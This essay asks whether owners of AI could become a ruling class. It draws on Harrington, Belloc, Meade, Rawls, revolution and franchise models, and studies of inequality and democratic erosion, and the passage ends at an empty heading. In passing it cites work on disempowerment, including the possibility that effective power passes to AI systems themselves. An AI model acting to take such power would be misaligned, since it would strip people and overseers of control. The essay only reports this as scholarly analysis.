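# Could the owners of AI become a ruling class and leave most people politically helpless?

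## The claim and the terms it uses

The claim is that the owners of artificial intelligence (AI) could become a ruling class and leave most people politically helpless. Rulers and the rich have always depended on the people below them to grow food, pay taxes and fill armies. Machines able to do all the necessary work would end that dependence, and most people might then have no way to make a government listen. Economists, AI researchers, political commentators and the head of one large AI company made versions of this argument in 2025 and 2026, some as a forecast and some as a worst case that governments should prevent.

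Popular versions of the claim often borrow the language of the Middle Ages. A writer on Daily Kos, an American political site, predicted in December 2025 that once machines do intellectual as well as physical labour, "the owners of AI systems become the new aristocracy". In *We Are Witnessing the Rise of a New Aristocracy*, Harris (2026) warned in the New York Times that where so few hold so much wealth, the rest soon stop sharing in self-government. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), Joel Kotkin says technology magnates already outrank elected leaders, much as the barons outmatched King John in 1215.

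People inside the industry share the worry. Most of Sun's acquaintances there expect the typical person to fare badly, according to *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, told a podcast that he was uneasy about how much power a few company heads had gained almost by accident (Fortune, 2026). For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts placed the centralization of power among the five most severe, and gave it a better than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures are expert judgments, which nobody can yet check against how often such harm occurs.

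### The chain

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A few people own powerful AI, meaning systems that can do most of what people now do with their minds and, through robots, with their hands.
2. Because AI does the work, most income goes to those owners (economists would say that the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, becomes very large).
3. The owners, and the governments that live on their taxes, no longer need anybody else's work.
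4. They can use AI to shape what the population believes and wants.
5. They can use AI to watch the population, and machines to enforce order in place of soldiers and police.
6. The majority therefore has no means of resisting.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the fullest academic account. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, presents the outcome as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very bad. In this scenario, governments anxious to stay ahead of rival countries exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then buy up or squeeze other firms, from their energy suppliers to the businesses that depend on their models. Once machines can replace workers, the elite no longer benefits materially from a healthy and educated population, and so loses its reason to pay for schools, pensions or a basic income. Surveillance suppresses dissent, and virtual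 worlds made by AI distract people who might otherwise protest.

Each step could fail even if the others held. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that, for AI catastrophes in general, every link in a causal sequence needs its own argument, and that evidence for one link is not evidence for the next.

On concentration, Carvalho considers a world in which leading developers have no "moat", the business term for protection from competitors. If anyone could build and run advanced AI cheaply, its makers would lose most of their market power. He thought this more likely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released a capable, low-cost model. The income from AI might also go to people other than its developers. The big profits of the internet went to platforms such as Google and Amazon rather than to the suppliers of network equipment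 that some investors had expected to collect them. Yet in Carvalho's account cheap AI would not by itself make the rich depend on the poor again, since a million owners of cheap robots would need workers as little as a dozen owners of expensive ones.

Being "not needed" also does not necessarily make people "helpless". In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy to states that live on oil and so have little reason to invest in their people. They offer Norway as a counterexample. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil but remains one of the world's most democratic countries, which they credit to institutions built before it found the oil. Norway still needs its people's work and gets most of its revenue from other sources, so the comparison with an AI economy is limited.

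The claim has two parts, that most people lose all influence and that the owners of AI gain it, and the first could come true without the second. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), asks what place rich owners would have once machines ran the companies as well. The old aristocracy supplied officers for the army, but machines could both plan and fight wars, and a state that commanded such machines would have no obvious need of shareholders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), also consider the possibility that effective power passes to the AI systems themselves.

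### Irrelevance, coercion and persuasion

Economic irrelevance, coercion and persuasion are different ways people could become helpless, though they appear in the chain as parts of one process.

Economic irrelevance means that people no longer contribute anything they could usefully withhold. A strike, for example, achieves nothing if the employer has no use for the strikers. But irrelevance alone may not make people politically helpless. Most pensioners do no paid work, and governments court them because they vote. Coercion stops people from withholding a contribution that is still needed. Enslaved workers in the American South grew the region's most valuable crop and had no say in its government, so being indispensable doesn't guarantee influence. Persuasion leaves people useful and free, but takes away their wish to resist or their belief that others would join them.

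Amodei draws part of this distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), separating citizens whom a government subdues by force from citizens who lose their influence because a small, very rich group steers policy and nobody needs their work. Each way of losing power also needs its own evidence. An AI system's ability to replace clerks is not evidence that it can change their votes, and a camera network's ability to find protesters is not evidence about the demand for labour.

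### Political leverage

Political leverage is what people can give or withhold that makes rulers heed them. It takes five main forms:

- Work. Shipyard workers in Gdańsk went on strike in August 1980, and by the end of the month Poland's communist government had accepted independent trade unions.
- Taxes. Millions of people in Britain did not pay the poll tax of 1990, and the next year the government announced that it would replace it.
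- Military service. Soldiers in Petrograd mutinied in early 1917 after orders to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days.
- Votes. Indira Gandhi, who had governed India under emergency powers since 1975, called an election in 1977 and lost it.
- Protest. Some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The East German security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

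AI affects some of these forms of leverage more than others. It could replace workers and soldiers directly, and a government that taxed AI profits would have less need to tax wages. It could also help police predict a protest and stop it early. AI does not take away anyone's vote, but proponents of the claim still fear for democracies because they think elections rest on the other forms of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because the state cannot run without them, and suggest that implicit influence may matter more. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse an order. Amodei likewise regards the economic need for the population as the final guarantee behind democracy. If they are right, a country could keep holding elections for some time after the results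 had stopped being binding. But if voting has a force of its own, the loss of work would be less dangerous politically than the chain implies.

### A test of political helplessness

People are politically helpless if they cannot change who rules or what the rulers do, even when most of them want to and try. A country meets this definition if the majority fails to get its way on each of several matters where it clearly disagrees with the rulers, at least one of them important to the rulers' own hold on power. In each case, polls or whatever other evidence exists must show that most people wanted the change, and they must have tried for years, by every means open to them, without changing either the rulers or the policy. A single lost election or broken strike is not enough, since majorities also lose through poor organisation or bad luck.

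A country with little open dissent is harder to judge, because its people may be content, afraid, or so effectively persuaded that no majority for change ever forms. The test then has to be hypothetical. If most people did come to want something else, could they find out that they were a majority, organise, and win?

Poverty, inequality and bad government are different from political helplessness. India's voters in 1977 were among the poorest in the world, and they removed their government. The United States has extreme wealth inequality, and its voters voted the president's party out of the White House in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Voters can also remove a corrupt or incompetent government at the next election.

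Politically helpless people can also live comfortably. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Omanis lived far better, though they could not vote their sultan out. They may not have been wholly helpless, because Eibl and Hertog attribute welfare spending in such states to the rulers' fear of revolt. Without that fear, a population would depend entirely on its rulers' goodwill for schools and hospitals.

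Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for people who stay prosperous but lose influence, and "absolute disempowerment" for people who also struggle to meet basic needs. Either could satisfy the test. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment "permanent" only when no realistic way back remains. They add that handing decisions to AI is not in itself disempowerment, as long as people can still take those decisions back.

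### Owning, controlling and using AI

"The owners of AI" is a loose phrase, and it runs together positions that different people may hold.

Owning a model means holding whatever legal rights exist in its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it up. Having a copy of the weights can matter more than owning them, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to copy. Controlling a company means deciding which models it trains, whom it serves and what it refuses to do. A person who owns a modest part of a company can control it if their shares carry extra votes, while millions of people who own a little of it through a pension fund have no say in these decisions.

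A person can also own what AI produces without owning the AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a test in which an AI system receives $100,000 and must research a market, design a product, have it manufactured and sell it. Carvalho observes that the main human left in this scenario is the owner of the $100,000. That person could rent the AI by the month and still keep the profit.

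Access alone is the weakest position because it only means permission to use a model on the provider's terms. The provider could cut off a disfavoured firm or country, or quietly supply it with a worse model. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* (2026) repeats Carvalho's example of model quality degrading by 1%, with the loss compounding over a decade. If that means a further 1% each year, the firm or country would end up almost 10% behind, and it would not be obvious who was responsible.

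These differences change how many people count as "the few". Harris estimated in April 2026 that at most about 3% of American households, or about four million, owned a stake in the AI companies or in the mostly private firms financing them. Amodei is uneasy about the handful of people who run the companies. The political theorist James Burnham raised an older version of the problem in 1941, when he predicted that managers would push capitalists aside. Milanović and Gilman argue in *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026) that managers became capitalists instead, and that about 3% of Americans now belong to the top tenth by both pay and income from capital. It is unclear whether AI will keep control and ownership in the same hands.

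### Full automation

Full automation means that machines can do all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Cost matters because a roofer can stay in business if a robot that does the same repairs is more expensive. The word "all" also matters, because workers' leverage may not fall in proportion to employment. If machines did 95% of the work but people still repaired the power lines, the repair crews could halt the economy. The strong form of the claim, in which owners need nobody, therefore requires full automation or something very close. Amodei expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, and predicts that it will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

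As of December 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can write software and deal with customers, but people still do most paid work. Full automation would have to cover work on building sites and in kitchens and hospital wards, as well as in offices. Amodei expects AI to speed up the development of robots for physical work, though he grants that some places will take years to adopt AI.

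## Property as the basis of political power, 1656–2001

The claim about AI rests on a much older idea, that whoever owns a country's main productive asset will end up governing it. The English political writer James Harrington gave the idea its classic form in 1656, seven years after the execution of King Charles I, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana*, which portrays England under an invented name. Harrington, who had attended the king in captivity, thought that a change in who owned the land was a deeper cause of the king's fall than royal misrule or factional quarrels. A statute had allowed nobles to sell their estates, and the monarchy, which depended on great landowners, lost its support as those estates broke up.

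### Harrington's balance of property

Harrington called property "dominion" and political rule "empire", and held that the distribution of property determines the form of rule. If one man owns far more land than everyone else combined, for example "three parts in four", he rules as an absolute monarch, as the Ottoman sultan did. If a nobility owns a share that large, the king has to govern with the nobles' agreement, as in Spain, Poland and, until shortly before Harrington wrote, England. If land is spread widely enough among the people that no small group owns more than the rest, the country is a commonwealth, or republic.

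Harrington offered three-quarters of the land as an example, without deriving it, but his remarks about an even split suggest why he wanted such a wide margin. If the nobles and the people each owned half the land, he expected them to struggle until one side had taken the other's share, as the people did in Athens and the nobles did in Rome. Suppose a country's land can feed 100,000 soldiers. If it is split evenly, each side can feed 50,000, and either might win. An owner of three-quarters can feed 75,000 against 25,000, so the others have little reason to fight.

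Land mattered to Harrington because it grew food. He reasoned that a person without bread becomes the servant of whoever feeds him, so a man who feeds a whole people rules them. He was answering Thomas Hobbes, who had argued in *Leviathan* that agreements between rulers and subjects are mere words without a sword to enforce them. Harrington replied that the sword needs an army to hold it, and that an army is "a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed". The sultan could ignore any bargain with his subjects because his cavalry lived on land he granted them, but a king whose soldiers were the tenants and retainers of his nobles had to keep his word.

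Harrington thought money was a weaker basis for rule than land because it can be moved. He made an exception for places such as Holland and Genoa, which had little land and lived by trade. By that standard almost every rich country today is an exception, so the theory has to apply to company shares as well as to land.

Harrington's remedy was an "agrarian", a law limiting estates. An owner with several sons and land worth more than £2,000 a year had to divide it among them, and nobody could buy land that took him above that limit. Harrington reckoned that England had enough land for 5,000 estates of that size, so the number of owners could never fall below 5,000. He thought that so many owners would not repeal the limit, because that would mean agreeing to rob one another, and that they would not bring back a king, because they would have to maintain him.

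He has a fictional young lord argue against the law. The lord, the eldest of five brothers and heir to £10,000 a year, warns that it will ruin families and discourage work. The lawgiver answers that four of the five brothers would gain from dividing the estate, and that people would still have plenty to work for because the law doesn't limit fortunes in money. He compares leaving everything to the eldest son with keeping one puppy and drowning the rest of the litter.

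The law protected better against a king than against an aristocracy. England had about five million people, so 5,000 landowners would have been a tiny elite. Harrington thought it almost impossible that ownership would become so concentrated, and he relied on secret ballots and regular rotation in office to keep the government under popular control.

### From small farms to the servile state

Thomas Hollis, an English admirer, reprinted the book and circulated it in the North American colonies, according to a modern selection, *Extracts from "The Commonwealth of Oceana"*. Several founders of the United States reasoned the same way. In 1776 John Adams wrote that political power follows the balance of property in land, and he wanted governments to make land easy to acquire. Thomas Jefferson proposed that Virginia give fifty acres to adults who had less. Noah Webster, defending the new federal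 constitution in 1787, wrote that national freedom rested entirely on a fairly equal division of land.

The Americans worried less than Harrington about who could feed an army and more about independence. A farmer who lived off his own fields had no landlord or employer who could pressure him to vote a certain way. But this freedom depended on land that settlers and their governments took from Native Americans, and many of the landowners who praised independence held slaves.

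A growing commercial economy could not give everyone a farm. Jackson's *Property-Owning Democracy* traces the later egalitarian idea of that name partly to republican writers of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries who accepted commerce. In 1797, Thomas Paine proposed giving people money instead of land. A tax on landed estates, collected once a generation, would fund a lump sum for every citizen on reaching adulthood and a pension in old age.

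By the twentieth century most people in Britain worked for wages and owned very little. In *The Servile State*, the Anglo-French writer Hilaire Belloc (1912) thought this arrangement unstable, because people were legally free while a few owners could grant or withhold their livelihood. He saw three ways it could become stable. Political officials could take over land and capital, or most families could come to own some. If neither happened, the law would compel people without property to work for those who had it, in exchange for a secure living. Belloc called this the servile state.

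Belloc expected well-meaning reformers to create the servile state by accident. He thought they would find it hard to take property from its owners but easy to regulate workers. Owners would accept regulations that left them in possession, and workers would accept them for better wages and security. *Wards of the State* describes this as a ruling elite securing political calm by sacrificing liberty. Belloc saw early signs in Britain's new national insurance scheme and in proposals to make arbitration of labour disputes compulsory. He wrote that a free man, unlike a slave, can bargain by withholding his labour, and workers would be giving up that power.

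Socialists denied that workers had any such freedom to sell. The World Socialist Movement's *Socialism versus the Servile State* argues that workers are already slaves to wages and that competition and insecurity are part of that slavery. Contrary to Belloc's forecast, Britain adopted more social insurance and minimum wages without imposing a general legal duty to work for private owners, apart from wartime controls. Trade union membership roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, and for some decades workers gained security and bargaining power at the same time.

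Belloc's owners also needed workers, or they would have had no reason to compel them. Full automation would end that need.

### Meade on automation

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade asked what would happen if output per hour became extremely high but practically all of it went to a few owners. His answer starts from the fact that employers in a competitive market pay workers according to what one more worker adds to output, which can be much less than the average output per worker. Suppose that ten workers and their machines make 100 units a day, and that nine workers could make 99. Each worker then earns about 1 unit, so all ten together earn about 10 and the owners of the machines keep about 90. Automation can widen the gap between average output and wages by raising total output while reducing what an extra worker adds.

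Meade had studied the same problem in Mauritius, a poor country where a small number of planters owned most of the best land and the population was growing fast. Wages had to be very low for everyone to find work. In the extreme case, where an extra worker added nothing to output, the wage would be zero and nearly all the island's income would go to "sugar barons".

To see what automation might do in Britain, he calculated the share of national income that goes to the richest group as

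*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*,

where *q* is the share of all income that people earn by working, *p* is the group's share of income from property and *l* is its share of earnings. In 1959 the 5% of Britons with the highest incomes received about 66% of property income and 17% of earnings. With *q* at 85%, roughly its level at the time, they would receive 24% of all income, and if automation cut *q* to 75% they would receive 29%. Meade stopped there, but the same formula gives them 61% if *q* falls to 10%. Even then nobody has taken anything from anyone. The same people simply own most of what now earns the money.

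Meade called the result the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" and found it hideous. A few automated industries would make their owners immensely rich, and most other people would compete for low-paid work as their butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. Under full automation, machines would do the servants' work as well.

Meade considered four remedies. The first was a high minimum wage, imposed by unions or by law. It would help workers who kept their jobs but push others into unemployment or worse-paid work, unless society rationed the available hours, which Meade thought wasteful. The second was a welfare state, which would let wages fall until everyone could find work and then tax the rich to top up the incomes of the poor. He preferred this to the minimum wage, but feared that the very steep taxes it required would discourage work and risk-taking. It would also leave ownership as unequal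 as before, and for Meade "an unequal distribution of property means an unequal distribution of power and status". People who own property can defy an employer or an official because they can live on it for a time. People who don't must earn a living from an employer or qualify for state support, and if machines did all the work, they would have only state support.

Under a property-owning democracy, Meade's third remedy, most people would own enough to draw a large part of their income from capital, and would work mainly to add to it or because they liked the work. To achieve this, Meade proposed taxing each person on the total they received in gifts and inheritance over a lifetime. A rich person could reduce the tax by leaving money to many people who had inherited little. Meade also wanted investment trusts and profit-sharing schemes to help people with small savings.

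The last remedy was a socialist state, in which the government would own the property and pay every citizen an equal dividend, while prices could still guide production. Meade distinguished between managing assets and owning them net of debt. Public bodies in Britain managed £21 billion of the country's £50 billion of real property, or about 42%, but the public debt was £28 billion, so the state's net ownership was minus 14%. Meade wanted to raise net ownership through an annual tax on wealth, but not to 100%, because people with no property of their own would lose the independence it gives. He therefore recommended a mixture of public and widely spread private ownership.

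His final programme also included better education and, because he believed in eugenics, measures to lower the birth rate of low earners relative to high earners. He warned that a country acting alone might lose its ablest people. He said much less about whether the owners whose wealth made the reforms necessary would have the power to block them.

### Rawls against the welfare state

The American philosopher John Rawls took the phrase "property-owning democracy" from Meade, who had borrowed it from British Conservatives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that a just society gives everyone equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Many readers took this as a defence of the welfare state. Rawls later called that reading a misunderstanding he had encouraged, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Property-Owning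 Democracy*.

In his 2001 restatement, Rawls objected that a welfare state can pay generous benefits and still leave a small class with "a near monopoly of the means of production" (quoted in Understanding Society's *property owning democracy*, 2010). That class would control the economy and, indirectly, much of politics. Poorer citizens would keep the right to vote and stand for office, but it would be worth less to them than to the rich. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and education before people enter the market, whereas a welfare state compensates those who have done badly in it. Rawls thought that democratic socialism with competing firms could also be just.

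The philosopher Martin O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (2009), imagines a society in which a small elite makes every decision about investment and production. Even if taxes and benefits made everyone's income equal, the elite would still decide what jobs existed and how the economy developed.

But O'Neill doubts that Rawls proved the political part of his case. Public money for parties and limits on campaign spending might stop the rich from turning wealth into political power, even if they kept the wealth. Rawls himself recommended such rules. And since legislatures make the rules of property, they could decide that owning a company does not include the right to spend its money on elections. Whether the rules would hold against very rich owners is a question of fact, and O'Neill faults Rawls for settling it without enough evidence. Rawls doubted that they would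 hold because he feared that a dominant few could use the state to "enact a system of law and property that ensures their dominant position".

### Whether property or power comes first

If politics sets the rules of property, political power may be as much a source of wealth as a result of it. Harrington's own examples can be read either way. The Ottoman sultan was the only landowner because his own law forbade anyone else to own land. Roman emperors gave their soldiers land for life in return for service in war, so the army came before the estates. Belloc describes something similar in England, where the Crown confiscated the monasteries' land in the sixteenth century and a small class of landowners ended up with most of it. That class later grew strong enough to challenge the Crown.

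Harrington acknowledged that force could reshape property to suit the government, but he predicted that a government that defied the balance of property without changing it would not last long. The spread of the vote is a hard test of that prediction. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30 in 1918, and to women on equal terms in 1928. By Meade's figures, the richest 10% owned 92% of personal wealth in 1911–13 and still owned 88% in 1936–38. Britain should therefore have been an aristocracy by Harrington's measure, yet universal suffrage has survived there for about a century.

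A defender of Harrington could reply that the voters later changed the balance. By 1960 elected governments were taxing the largest estates at 80% on death, and the richest 1%'s share of wealth had fallen from 69% to 42%. But two world wars had also destroyed fortunes, and two-thirds of the share the top 1% lost went to the next 9%. The poorer nine-tenths of the population still owned only 17%. A defender could also argue that the owners kept ruling despite the elections, but this would need evidence about who got their way.

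Harrington may also have overlooked the power people get from their work and military service. Britons without property worked in the factories and served in the mass armies of two world wars, which the state fed from taxes and loans rather than great estates. If this work and service are why people who owned almost nothing could win the vote and keep it, full automation would make Harrington's rule truer than it was in 1656, when even the sultan needed horsemen to fight for him.

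## Does concentrated property weaken democracy? Models and evidence, 2000–2026

Britain's rich still owned most of the country's wealth in 1918, yet they let Parliament give the vote to a poorer majority that could tax them. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), which argues that elites extended the vote to head off revolution, because the poor would not have believed any smaller promise.

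### The vote as a credible promise

Their model has a rich elite that holds power and a poorer majority that can sometimes threaten to revolt. The elite would rather share some income than lose everything, so it offers concessions. But the threat is temporary, because the crowds that a war or slump brings into the streets eventually go home. The poor know that the elite could promise pensions during the unrest and cancel them a year later, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because it lets them set taxes in quiet years too.

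The condition for a revolt is simplest in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, published in 2006. Let *Y* be the country's total income and θ the share that goes to the rich. If nothing changes, the majority has the rest, (1 − θ)*Y*. A successful revolt takes everything from the rich, but the disorder destroys a fraction µ of all income, so the majority ends up with (1 − µ)*Y*. The majority gains from revolting if

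(1 − µ)*Y* > (1 − θ)*Y*, which simplifies to θ > µ.

In words, the rich's share of income must be larger than the fraction of income that a revolt would destroy.

Two invented examples illustrate the condition. In the first country, total income is 100, the rich receive 60, and a revolt would destroy 50. The majority has 40 and would have 50 after a revolt, so the threat is real and the elite must concede something. In the second country, the rich receive 80 out of 100, but a revolt would destroy 90. The majority has 20 and would have only 10 after a revolt, so the elite can safely ignore the majority, although inequality is worse than in the first country.

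The first country also shows why concessions may not be enough. Suppose the rich are a tenth of the population and taxes cost nothing to collect. A 20% tax on everyone, paid out equally, would take 8 from the majority and give it 18, raising its income from 40 to 50 and removing the reason to revolt. But if the threat of revolt returns only one year in ten, the elite will pay only one year in ten. Even if the elite shared all income equally in those years, giving the majority 90, the majority's income would average 45, still less than a revolt would bring. With the vote, the majority could have up to 90 every year. The elite would still keep at least 10, while a revolt would leave it with nothing.

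If the threat returned every other year, the majority could expect an average of 65, and the elite could keep power by paying each time. A population always ready to revolt may therefore get welfare instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance, and a Prussian elite kept real power until the army collapsed in 1918. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote sooner.

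The British record fits the theory fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he intended his reform to make revolution unnecessary. Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. In Sweden, conservatives accepted voting reform in 1918 amid an economic crisis and mass protests, a year after the revolution in Russia.

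But voting does not always bring the redistribution the model assumes. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that inequality does not always fall when countries become democratic. It tended to rise in some, including those where a few people owned most of the land. A majority that expected this would value the vote less.

The condition also compares what the majority has as a group before and after a revolt, but each person decides individually whether to risk their life. Everyone benefits from a successful revolution, including those who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to let others fight. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss how revolutionaries overcome this problem. The Vietnamese communists, for example, gave land to peasants who cooperated with them, although communist doctrine favoured collective farms. For most of the book, however,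 the model assumes that the majority has already solved the problem. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that this leaves out the main obstacle to revolution, the difficulty of acting together, and focuses on inequality instead. North Koreans would probably gain a great deal from removing their rulers, but they have almost no way to organise.

In this model, as full automation pushes the owners' share of income towards 100%, other people have less and less to lose, and a revolt would leave them better off unless it destroyed nearly everything. Owners would be safe only if the losses from a revolt rose too, for example if they could disable their data centres remotely or if machines made revolt far more dangerous for those who tried it. The losses could also fall, because a fully automated economy might go on producing for whoever controlled it, whereas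 revolutionaries who seize a factory need its workers and engineers to cooperate.

Most leading AI companies are in countries where people already have the vote, so it matters more whether the rich would try to take it back. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions*, very unequal democracies are the least likely to last, because redistribution costs the elite more, which gives them a stronger motive for a coup. In the invented examples above, full equality would cost the elite 50 in the first country and 70 in the second.

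### Other explanations of why people got the vote

In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix argued that the type of wealth matters as much as its distribution. In his account, owners tolerate democracy if they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then tax it lightly to keep it from leaving. Landowners and rulers who live on oil cannot move their assets, so they have more reason to resist elections. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise expect democracy to be less stable where the elite's wealth is mostly land or other easily taxed assets.

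AI wealth is partly mobile and partly fixed. A company can copy model weights to another country within hours, but it cannot move a data centre or the power station that supplies it. If most of the value lies in the weights, Boix's theory implies that AI owners will put up with elections because elections cannot cost them much. Voters would keep their democracy but be unable to tax the largest source of income. If the value lies in the data centres, AI owners are more like landowners, and the theory predicts that they will fight redistribution harder.

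In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the push for representation came mainly from newly rich groups, rather than the poor, because these groups feared that the ruling elite would take their property. Income inequality can therefore rise just before a country becomes more democratic, as people outside the ruling elite make new fortunes. Unequal land ownership makes democratization less likely, because it reflects the strength of the old elite. Movements led by the newly rich may do little for the poor. After the reform of 1832 gave many middle-class men in Britain the vote, the electorate was 813,000 in a country of about 24 million.

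This theory predicts that people who grow rich from AI in an autocracy will press for courts and parliaments that can restrain the ruler. China's recent experience does not fit this prediction well. In November 2020 its regulators halted a huge share sale by the financial technology company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. Ma largely withdrew from public life, and no movement of entrepreneurs for political representation followed. In a democracy, the theory implies that AI owners will support existing institutions as long as those institutions protect their property.

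Some historians explain the British reforms by rivalry within the elite. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866 and then passed a more generous one the next year, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election and could have foreseen it. The 1867 act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the rural counties, where they were strong.

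Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed another motive for elites to extend the vote in 2004. Politicians could win over a small electorate by handing out favours to a few people, but a larger one made them offer things that benefited many, such as clean water and sewers, which much of the elite also wanted. Competing AI owners might also seek public support against one another, but only while the public's votes or cooperation could still decide which of them won.

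A fourth explanation is that governments needed millions of men to fight and had to give them something in return, such as the vote. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni have built a formal model of this exchange. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners there demanded "one man, one vote, one gun". Britain's act of 1918 let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19 and barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. This explanation is hard to separate from the fear of revolution, because the demand for soldiers and the threat of revolt both peaked around the end of the First World War.

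If machines did the fighting, governments would lose this reason to grant the vote, but they might not take the vote away from people who already had it. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both still hold elections. But both countries still needed their people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases do not show what would happen if a government no longer needed its people as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

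Ideas about justice may have mattered as well. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that such ideas explain why poor men got the vote, because Enlightenment ideas had spread through Europe decades before most of the reforms. They think changing values mostly explain women's suffrage in Britain, which threatened nobody's fortune. An elite may therefore extend rights without being forced to if doing so costs it little, and very rich AI owners could afford to be generous.

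### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

In the twentieth century, many democracies ended in military coups. Now it is more common for an elected leader to gradually weaken the courts, the press and the fairness of elections, which political scientists call democratic erosion or backsliding. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) tested whether erosion is more common in unequal countries.

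The study covered 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020 and used expert ratings of each country's institutions. A country counted as eroding if the ratings showed a clear decline both in the checks that courts and legislatures place on the government and in those that come from voters, journalists and civic groups. The decline also had to come from a power grab by the leader. Twenty-two countries went through 23 periods of erosion, which lasted nine years on average.

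Rau and Stokes then estimated how likely a country's democracy was to be eroding in any given year, using the country's Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits. The risk was about 4% for a country as equal as Sweden (0.264 in 2017), 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States (0.384), and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. Each additional 0.01 on the Gini coefficient raised the odds of erosion by about 7%. Older democracies were no safer than young ones, and greater national wealth gave at most weak protection. The link with inequality held across more than a hundred versions of the analysis.

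A Gini coefficient for income can miss the growth of AI fortunes, because a founder whose shares rise by a billion dollars may have no extra income that year. Wealth is also distributed more unequally than income. The poorest half of the world's people receive less than a tenth of all income and own only 2% of all wealth, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. When Rau and Stokes used wealth instead of income, they found that democratic erosion was more common where the top 1% or 10% owned a larger share. The top 1%'s share of wealth was the best predictor of all, but by too small a margin to show that wealth matters more than income.

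These results also do not prove that inequality causes democratic erosion. Something else, such as a history of slavery or ethnic conflict, could make a country both unequal and politically fragile. Rau and Stokes still found the link when they compared each country with itself over time, a method that removes the influence of anything that stays constant. It cannot rule out causes that change over time, such as a financial crisis that increases inequality and also discredits the government.

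Political polarisation was also associated with democratic erosion, but this link is harder to interpret. Rau and Stokes think that inequality weakens democracy partly by dividing voters into hostile camps, but polarisation may in turn make it harder to agree on policies that reduce inequality. Erosion could also increase inequality if leaders enriched their friends, although Rau and Stokes consider this an unlikely explanation for their results. In Bolivia and Ecuador, incomes became more equal while presidents weakened democratic institutions.

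The study also rests on only 23 periods of erosion, however many country-years the researchers analysed, and some political scientists question whether expert ratings reliably measure democratic decline. Stokes's later book, *The Backsliders*, builds on the same finding, according to the University of Chicago's *A new book highlights the economic inequality*, so it is not independent confirmation.

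In contrast, an earlier conference paper by Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no clear evidence across countries that inequality damages the quality of democracy. Inequality fell in Brazil in the 2000s but its democracy did not improve, while Turkey's democracy declined without any apparent change in inequality. They argue that rich people have little reason to undermine democracy because it protects property better than dictatorship does. The two studies measure different things, since the quality of a democracy can vary a good deal without an elected leader dismantling it. Inequality and democratic decline could also be linked on average, even if Turkey and Brazil don't fit the pattern.

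Even if inequality causes democratic erosion, the process does not look much like rule by property owners. In Rau and Stokes's account, people who feel left behind lose faith in courts and legislatures and vote for a leader who attacks those institutions. Some of these leaders tax the rich or spend more on the poor. AI could therefore weaken democracy by increasing inequality, without giving power to its owners. Erosion also does not leave people politically helpless, at least in its early stages. Brazilian voters removed Jair Bolsonaro in 2022, and Polish voters ended eight years of rule by the Law and Justice party in 2023.

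### Whose preferences American policy follows

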